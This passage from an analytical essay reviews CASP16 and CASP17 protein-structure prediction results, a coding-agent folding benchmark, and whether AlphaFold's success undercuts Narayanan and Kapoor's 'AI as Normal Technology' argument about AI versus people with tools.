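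Some complexes were too hard for every group. H1265, from the human immune system, has 27 chains of two kinds, which touch each other in four ways. Kihara's laboratory came closest, predicting the roughly triangular outline, but it got the contacts wrong, so its model twisted in the opposite direction from the real complex.

### Antibodies

Antibodies are immune proteins that recognise a particular target, called an antigen. Many modern drugs are antibodies, so predicting how they bind would be valuable. But AlphaFold has much less evidence for how an antibody binds its antigen than it has for most complexes. Proteins that have long worked together have correlated mutations, just as touching residues within one protein do. An antibody's binding loops lack these correlations with the antigen because the loops differ from one antibody to the next and have no long shared history with it.

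CASP16 had eight of these antibody targets, three of which used nanobodies, a smaller type of antibody. Kozakovvajda was the clear winner, with an acceptable first model for five of the eight. ClusPro, an automatic server from the same laboratory, had three. Wallner and Zheng, the two best groups on antibodies at CASP15, had improved their AlphaFold-based methods since then, but Wallner had one acceptable first model and Zheng had two, while ColabFold had none.

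From Zhang and colleagues' account, kozakovvajda's method seems to have worked as follows:

1. AlphaFold generated a varied set of models for the antibody and the antigen separately.
2. A docking program tried billions of ways to place one against the other. It used the fast Fourier transform, a mathematical shortcut that scores a huge number of positions at once.
3. Energy functions from ClusPro selected the most promising positions.
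4. Simulations of atomic motion and AlphaFold-Multimer refined them.
5. AlphaFold-Multimer's confidence scores determined the final order.

The physics-based search was therefore important, but AlphaFold supplied the starting shapes and helped choose the final prediction. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success came from the traditional part. The extra starting positions may have helped mainly by giving AlphaFold more varied options to refine.

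The kozakovvajda team used far more computing than AF3-server, which submitted only five models per target. To test whether this explained the team's better results, Zhang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 themselves with 1,000 seeds, which gave 5,000 models per target. For each target, they chose the model with the highest AlphaFold 3 confidence score for the contact between antibody and antigen. Only two of the eight chosen models had a DockQ above 0.49, and the average was well below kozakovvajda's.

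The 5,000 models included a good one for five of the eight targets, so AlphaFold 3 often generated a roughly correct model but did not select it. Perfect selection might have removed most of kozakovvajda's advantage. For one nanobody target, H1244, no model was acceptable among AlphaFold 3's 5,000, MassiveFold's 8,040 or the submissions from all the CASP16 teams. The real contact was small, and the programs tended to predict larger ones.

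Eight targets are too few to show that kozakovvajda's method is generally better. Results on antibodies can also change sharply between rounds. At CASP15, Wallner and Zheng each produced acceptable models for five targets and ClusPro for two, almost the reverse of the CASP16 results in 2024. The CASP16 targets were harder by ColabFold's scores, but that does not explain why ClusPro improved while the other two got worse. The assessors suspect a real advance in method.

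The gap between kozakovvajda, a human group, and ClusPro, a server, does not measure human judgement, because the human group had a later deadline and may have done a more extensive search.

### RNA and drug-like molecules

Like proteins, some RNAs fold into definite shapes. AlphaFold 3 can predict these shapes, but no group at CASP16 predicted them well. Vfold, the leading group, combined AlphaFold 3 with an older method that models the physics of RNA. Its average TM-score was only 0.05 higher than that of default AlphaFold 3. For complexes that contained RNA or DNA, the two were practically equal, with average DockQ scores of 0.18 and 0.17.

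Both approaches did very badly when no related structure was available. The best models usually reproduced the standard base pairs that hold RNA's double-helical stretches together, but rarely the irregular pairs that help determine the rest of its shape. On target R1205, the closest model contained none of the six irregular pairs in the experimental structure.

AlphaFold 3 also made some elementary mistakes. When Elofsson used it to model RNA complexes with several chains, 309 of the 420 models had chains that passed through each other. He discarded these and reran the server until he had five models without serious overlaps. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason for the poor results is lack of data, since the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

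Default AlphaFold 3 comfortably outperformed every participating group at predicting where and how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Pharmaceutical companies provided 228 unpublished structures of such molecules bound to four proteins. CASP included AlphaFold 3 as a control, and its median error was just over 1 Å. Among the participating groups, kozakovvajda was again the most accurate by this measure. AutoDock Vina, a popular traditional docking program, did considerably worse, mainly because it failed on the molecules for one of the four proteins.

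Experts could not make full use of AlphaFold 3, so this result does not show that they add nothing to it. During the contest, its web server offered only a short list of small molecules, so Elofsson had to run it with the most similar molecule on the list and then lay the real one over that molecule. The other teams faced the same restriction, which made the comparison closer to those of 2018 and 2020, when AlphaFold competed against people who did not have it.

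AlphaFold 3's average error was nearly 2 Å, because some of its predictions were badly wrong. For almost every molecule, including those on which AlphaFold 3 failed, at least one team had submitted an accurate prediction. Someone who could pick out the most accurate of several programs' predictions would therefore have beaten AlphaFold 3 alone. The targets were also relatively easy, because the Protein Data Bank already contained similar molecules and complexes for many of them.

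### CASP17 and the end of the AlphaFold team

By CASP17 in 2026, DeepMind no longer had a team devoted to AlphaFold. The *Financial Times* reported the break-up that summer. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, writes that some members left the company and others moved to different Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company DeepMind had launched. John Jumper announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. DeepMind told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. DeepMind's public database and prediction server remain available.

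John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised by the break-up. He thought DeepMind had picked structure prediction because it offered a clear test of success, and had then succeeded. Randolph adds that other laboratories had already reproduced and extended much of the work, as RoseTTAFold and OpenFold showed. Moult also said that several related problems remained unsolved, including how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. The break-up therefore had more to do with DeepMind's priorities than with the state of the science.

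The CASP17 meeting took place in Rome in November 2026. The most successful entrant reported so far is a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, led by Zheng Wei and Meng Xiangfei. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a story for the news agency Xinhua, list its first places:

- single proteins, both on the combined score and on overall accuracy of structure;
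- the number of copies of each chain in a complex;
- protein complexes overall, and immune complexes as a separate group;
- complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, among servers only;
- estimating the accuracy of models of protein complexes and single nucleic acids.

The team's system, EnsembleFold, follows the approach that had worked in the two previous rounds. It collects additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel on the Tianhe supercomputer, and selects from the candidates. If EnsembleFold worked as described, its success came from an automated pipeline that people designed, but Mao and Yang do not say how much the team intervened during the contest.

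Their information came from the Tianjin centre, which was part of the winning team, and they report ranks without scores. First place in so many categories suggests that combining programs still worked better than the alternatives, but it does not show how far EnsembleFold was ahead of default AlphaFold 3. By then AlphaFold 3 was more useful to expert teams than it had been in 2024, because DeepMind had released the code after CASP16 and teams could run it without a daily limit and give it their own alignments.

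### Coding agents in place of the experts

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (December 2026) tests whether general-purpose AI can do the expert's job with the older tools. Zheng, Chen and colleagues gave CASP16 targets to 12 coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent had a fixed amount of time to produce a structure with all its atoms and could not use any other neural network, including AlphaFold.

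In the open-book version, agents could search databases of sequences and known structures. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9, enough for a roughly correct fold on a typical protein. In the closed-book version, without those databases, it averaged 24.1, barely better than a random prediction.

The open-book average also combines very different results for easy and hard proteins. The agents came near AlphaFold 3's accuracy when a close template existed, but their average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's when a search found no template. Expert teams before AlphaFold were also weak on proteins without templates, though they had built specialised software over many years, while the agents had to write theirs within a time limit.

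The agents also had trouble judging their own work. Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested whether energy calculations could identify the better of two attempts by the same agent in one session. Rosetta and a traditional force field, which calculates the physical forces between atoms, both did barely better than chance. AlphaFold's own confidence estimates are much more informative, though they often fail on complexes.

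The benchmark was not blind, because CASP16 had ended two years earlier and the agents could have seen some of the structures in training. Their low closed-book score suggests they could not simply reproduce the answers from memory, but they may still have recalled general facts about a protein family and used them to find a template. Ouyang (2026), in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that such models depend on what they remember. He tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 some months earlier and checked its written reasoning for signs of memorisation.

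Zheng, Chen and colleagues conclude that people have greatly underestimated coding agents at this task. The open-book score supports that conclusion for agents working without specialised networks. But the CASP teams of 2022 and 2024 earned their lead by finding more sequences for AlphaFold, trimming its input and choosing among thousands of models. The benchmark bans other neural networks, so it does not test whether an agent could do the same.

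## What the case shows about AI and people with tools

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. One of their reasons is that even advanced AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI. AlphaFold looks like a counterexample because it beat expert teams that already had strong software.

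### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

They make two separate statements:

- No useful definition of intelligence would rank AI above people who have AI to help them.
- In relatively few real-world tasks are human limitations so serious that AI can "blow past human performance", as it does in chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of intelligence on how people gained their abilities. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have made them vastly more powerful. The two treat AI as one more tool, so they count what it can do among the abilities of the people who use it.

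They have two reasons to expect that few tasks will be like chess. One is that machines calculate much faster than people, but most work doesn't require fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automated tools for the fast parts.

The other reason is irreducible error, the part of the error that no method can remove because the outcome is partly random. Even a perfect forecaster would call only half of all fair coin tosses correctly, so AI could not do better than a person who gets half of them right. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to this limit in many fields. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

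They also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each stage of practice on real roads had to be safe before the next could begin.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss AlphaFold in the essay or in their reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In *Could AI slow science?* (2025) they mention it once, as a breakthrough that a citation-based measure of disruptive research does not capture. Scott Alexander argues against them in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), but his examples on the limits of human ability are forecasting and persuasion. The blogger oliviahelens does use AlphaFold against them in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), arguing that protein structure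 prediction does not depend on speed and that people were nowhere near an irreducible limit.

### The argument in premises

The full argument from AlphaFold runs as follows:

1. AlphaFold's rivals at CASP were experts with strong tools.
2. AlphaFold beat them by a wide margin.
3. The AI itself caused the lead.
4. Structure prediction is representative of scientific work.
5. Therefore, AI can far surpass people with tools in science.

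AlphaFold's rivals were experts with strong tools. The runner-up in 2020 used a neural network much like AlphaFold 1, so AlphaFold 2 beat people who already had AI, though a weaker kind. That makes the result harder to dismiss than a win over people with simple tools.

The argument depends on CASP14 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2's summed z-score was 169 per cent higher than the runner-up's. AlphaFold's lead at CASP13 in 2018 was only 12 per cent, and it came from the harder proteins.

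The AI also needed little human help during that contest, since DeepMind's operators added only 1 to 2 points of GDT_TS per domain. But people had invented the program, and the step from AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2 was itself scientific research, which a team carried out with computers and public data. AI outperformed experts with tools at predicting structures, but one group of people with tools outperformed the others at designing prediction methods.

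AI has far surpassed experts with strong tools in at least one scientific task. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for this, because they wrote "relatively few" tasks rather than none. AlphaFold seriously challenges their view only if many other scientific tasks resemble protein structure prediction.

### Two baselines

"People with tools" can mean experts with the tools that existed before the AI, or experts who also have the AI. Suppose experts score 65 on a test with the older tools, the AI alone scores 85, and experts using the AI score 88. The AI does far better than experts with the older tools, but experts who use the AI still do better than the AI alone.

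In the 2020 round of CASP, AlphaFold 2 competed against experts who had the older tools, and it led a composite of its rivals' best models by about 18 points on the hardest proteins. By the 2022 and 2024 rounds, experts could use AlphaFold themselves, and the best teams beat default AlphaFold by a few points on single proteins and by much more on antibodies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's statement about intelligence is about people who have the AI, so the 2020 result can't refute it. Their prediction about chess-like tasks refers to "human performance", but they don't define that term precisely. For forecasting they specify "simple automated tools", which suggests they mean people without the AI in question. By that standard, predicting the structure of a single protein is one of the few tasks in which AI has far surpassed people.

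A biologist who wants the best available structure should care about how the AI alone compares with experts who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on this comparison. They think people can keep advanced AI under control partly because AI systems will not be much more capable than people who use AI.

The older baseline also matters to the experts themselves, because it shows whether they can still compete without the AI. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, discusses what happens when people running companies can't. Cotra pointed out that once companies use AI, an AI that runs a company alone has to compete with teams of people and AI, which raises the standard for "human-level" performance. But people might then have to let AI make every decision, and would be chief executives in name only.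 Narayanan agreed that companies will become uncompetitive without AI, but compared this to running a company without the internet today. He expects jobs to shift towards whatever AI can't yet do.

In protein prediction, the highest-ranked group that did not use AlphaFold came 28th in 2022. By then, the leading teams had shifted to finding more sequences for AlphaFold and choosing among its models.

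### Counting AI as a tool

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is true by definition. A team with an AI system can always submit the system's answer unchanged, so a team that uses it perfectly can't score lower than the AI alone. oliviahelens objects that they treat "human plus AI" as the unit of comparison, so any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human. Alexander makes a similar objection with a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017). In some sense a person standing on a train is larger than the train alone, but that is no reason to doubt that trains are larger than people.

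These objections succeed against the weakest version of the claim. A chess player can match a strong engine by copying its moves, without contributing anything.

The claim becomes testable if it means that people add something to the AI. The quantity to measure is

gain = score of people with the AI − score of the AI alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the gain is close to zero in chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Their view is meaningful only if the gain is positive in most other fields.

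CASP measures this gain directly. In 2024 the gain was large for antibodies but small for single proteins, where Elofsson's own choices among AlphaFold 3's models made no significant difference.

The gain can also be negative, because real teams don't always use AI well. In the less favourable of the two 2024 rankings, the AlphaFold 3 server with standard settings came 29th of 120, ahead of 91 entries, although every team could have used it. Some of those teams may have wanted to test their own methods more than to win. Even so, access to an AI system doesn't guarantee that people will match it.

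Credit for an automatic pipeline is harder to assign. Yang-Server beat default AlphaFold without human intervention, but experts had designed it. People added several points if we count the pipeline as their contribution, but almost nothing during the contest if we count it as part of the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably credit the people, since designing such a pipeline takes expertise. That argument would no longer hold if an AI system designed an equally good pipeline, and the CASP results up to 2024 do not show whether any AI system can do this.

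### Whether speed explains the lead

Speed does not explain why AlphaFold beat its rivals. The other teams also had computers, and CASP gave human groups three weeks per protein. If AlphaFold 2 had taken all three weeks to produce the same models, it would have won by the same margin. More time might not have helped the other teams, because their programs sometimes scored a wrong fold above the right one.

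AlphaFold's speed matters when it is compared with experiments. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind describing the achievement as "a billion years of PhD time" done in one year. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, AlphaFold 2 has predicted 200 million structures, so Hassabis's figure comes to five years of PhD time per structure. The figure does not compare AlphaFold's speed with that of rival programs, which also took far less than five years per protein.

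AlphaFold's rivals lost because of a different human limitation. Nobody could write down the rule that connects a sequence alignment to a structure, but a network could learn it from examples. oliviahelens is therefore right that AI can far surpass people in tasks where speed is not the main obstacle.

Once the Baker laboratory had an outline of AlphaFold 2's design, it took less than six months to build a program that outperformed its own second-placed entry. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this shows the limitation was temporary. But the new program was also a neural network that had learned the rule from examples, so the experts had caught up by using the same kind of AI, and they still could not write the rule down.

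### How much room the experts had left

AlphaFold could win by so much only because its rivals were far from the limit of what was possible. Errors in experimental structures make a GDT_TS of about 90 the practical maximum. On the hardest proteins of 2020, the rivals' best models averaged 66.5 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6. AlphaFold 2 therefore closed about 77 per cent of the gap between its rivals and the maximum:

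(84.6 − 66.5) / (90 − 66.5) = 0.77.

oliviahelens gives a starker contrast, with people stuck at about 40 per cent accuracy and AlphaFold at about 90 per cent. That overstates the lead at the contest itself. It also overlooks the progress that the expert teams had made since 2012.

Before 2012, however, scores on the hardest proteins had barely improved for about ten years. Anyone judging by the experts' progress might have concluded that they had reached the limit.

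Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make this mistake about forecasting. He argues that they would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits in 1980, individual "superforecasters" (the small group whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be unusually accurate) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Each time, better people or better methods raised the record. Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason for the limit to be exactly what the best people achieve now.

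In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never treated human ability as fixed. Better polls and training improve forecasts, and the people being compared with the machine can use AI too. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so trained teams with simple tools can extract almost all the information there is.

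AlphaFold supports Alexander's general warning, because the level of accuracy at which experts had long plateaued was not a limit. But it provides little evidence about elections, because nobody knows how accurately even a perfect forecaster could predict one. Protein experts knew how far below the maximum they were, since most single proteins fold into a definite structure and experiments had shown how accurate a perfect prediction could be.

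The evidence on forecasting itself is more relevant. oliviahelens cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found language models about 20 per cent behind superforecasters and projected that they would catch up by mid-2027. Catching up would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, but a clear lead over teams of such people would contradict it.

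### The chess comparison

In chess, people lost to computers before they stopped being useful as partners to them. World champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. From 1998 he argued that a person and a computer together, a "centaur", could beat the strongest computer alone. According to oliviahelens, the human partner became useless around 2013, about 16 years after Kasparov's defeat.

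Single-protein prediction seems to be going the same way as chess, but faster. The top group's lead over ColabFold fell from 6.9 points of GDT_HA in 2022 to 5.2 in 2024, four years after AlphaFold 2's win. For an ordinary protein, a biologist can now do little to improve on the default model, much as a chess player can do little to improve on the engine's move.

There are still exceptions. MULTICOM's developers greatly improved one model because they knew that viral tail fibres are normally straight, whereas a chess player with a modern engine has no comparable knowledge to add.

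The gains on ordinary proteins are also small for a different reason than in chess, where engines have pulled further and further ahead of people. Predictions of single proteins are now often as accurate as the experiments used to check them, so neither an expert nor a better AI can improve them much.

Expert teams still had a substantial lead over default AlphaFold on complexes and antibodies in 2024. That lead may not last, because people working with chess engines also had an advantage over engines alone in the early years of computer chess, but later lost it. On antibodies, a later version of AlphaFold might remove much of the lead just by choosing better among the structures it predicts.

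### How representative the task is

CASP is a good test of structure prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI benchmarks often measure something other than professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, for example, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the skills lawyers need. CASP largely avoids this problem because it uses real proteins with unpublished structures. AlphaFold 2's models also helped laboratories solve crystal structures during the contest.

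But Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that tasks that are easier to measure tend to be less like the complex work of a profession. Structure prediction is unusually easy to measure.

| Task | Fixed question? | How to score the result | Past examples to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Win, draw or loss | Unlimited, through self-play |
| Structure prediction | Yes | Distance from the experimental structure | About 132,000 different structures |
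| Forecasting elections | Yes | Accuracy, once the votes are in | Few comparable elections |
| Running an experiment | Partly | Often unclear whether the method or the idea failed | Much of the know-how is unwritten |
| Choosing a research problem | No | Importance, often clear only years later | Few, and experts disagree about them |

AlphaFold depends heavily on the archive of past examples. AlphaFold 3 does much worse on RNA than on proteins, probably because far fewer RNA structures are known. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the outside world limits AI's progress. AlphaFold 2 could train in under two weeks because experimental laboratories had already spent about 50 years on the slow work of determining protein structures.

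There is no such archive for choosing research problems, and no quick score. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move. Geologists had tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers on that theory would have produced the same progress. At CASP, people chose the problem before AlphaFold received a sequence. Laboratories decided which proteins were worth studying, and the organisers decided what counted as a good answer.

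Accurate prediction also doesn't always bring understanding. Astronomers could predict the motions of the planets about equally well with the Earth or the Sun at the centre, but the Sun-centred model was a far simpler explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well but didn't learn the law of gravity. AlphaFold similarly predicts a protein's structure without explaining how the protein folds.

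This objection matters less when scientists mainly want a practical result. Narayanan and Kapoor give weather forecasting and materials synthesis as examples, and structure prediction is often another. A crystallographer can use a predicted model to interpret X-ray data without knowing how the protein folds.

Experiments also remain necessary. Tech Policy Press points out that checking even one structure can take years, so nobody could check more than a small fraction of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions. CASP could score AlphaFold only because laboratories had determined each target's structure experimentally.

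How much AlphaFold speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the project consists of finding structures. If a step takes up a fraction f of the time, and AI makes that step s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. Suppose that finding a structure takes one year of a five-year project. Even an instant and perfect prediction would cut the total only to four years, which makes the project 1.25 times as fast. The benefit is much larger if the project could not have gone ahead at all without the structure.

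Studies suggest that AlphaFold 2 has had a modest effect on its users' overall output. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that links to AlphaFold 2 raised publication rates by 2.5 per cent for individual researchers and 5.1 per cent for laboratories, similar to the effect of other frontier advances in the field. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 or those other advances received 25 to 30 per cent more citations. Publication counts are a crude measure, since a good structure can improve a paper without leading to another one. But if structure prediction had been the main obstacle for these researchers, we would expect a larger increase.

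Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also divide research into stages. They class AlphaFold as a strong aid to design and describe the tools for generating research questions as subtler. They also distinguish biology, which has plenty of data, from physics, where researchers have few anomalies to work from.

For these reasons, AlphaFold's win does not show that AI can far surpass people with tools in science as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor can also point out that AlphaFold is a narrow tool, like the automated parts of a reactor's controls. Its users decide which proteins to model and what to do with the results, so its greater accuracy has not reduced their control.

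Critics can still argue that structure prediction is less exceptional than it looks. Before AlphaFold, experts chose templates, looked for domain boundaries by eye and searched the literature for clues. This work seemed to require judgement, but AlphaFold predicted structures more accurately with very little human judgement. Experts' use of judgement in a task is therefore weak evidence that AI can't take it over. Structure prediction also didn't always have a large archive of solved structures and an exact way to score predictions. Scientists built both over several decades, and they could do the same for other problems.

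oliviahelens adds the example of theorem proving, where AI systems have found new proofs for problems that people had worked on for years. This example has become much stronger during 2026. Like structure prediction, it offers a fixed question and a reliable way to check the answer, but it doesn't depend on decades of expensive laboratory measurements. The slow pace of experiments therefore can't protect every scientific field from rapid progress in AI.

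AlphaFold's limits also don't apply to all AI. It can't choose a research problem because DeepMind built it only to predict structures, whereas language models can at least propose problems and plan experiments. How well they do so has to be tested separately. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, members of Alexander's group write that they expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. AlphaFold does no AI research, so its record can't support or refute this forecast, which is the group's main one.

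Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how many tasks count as "relatively few", so no single case in which AI far surpasses experts can refute their prediction, though each new one weakens it.
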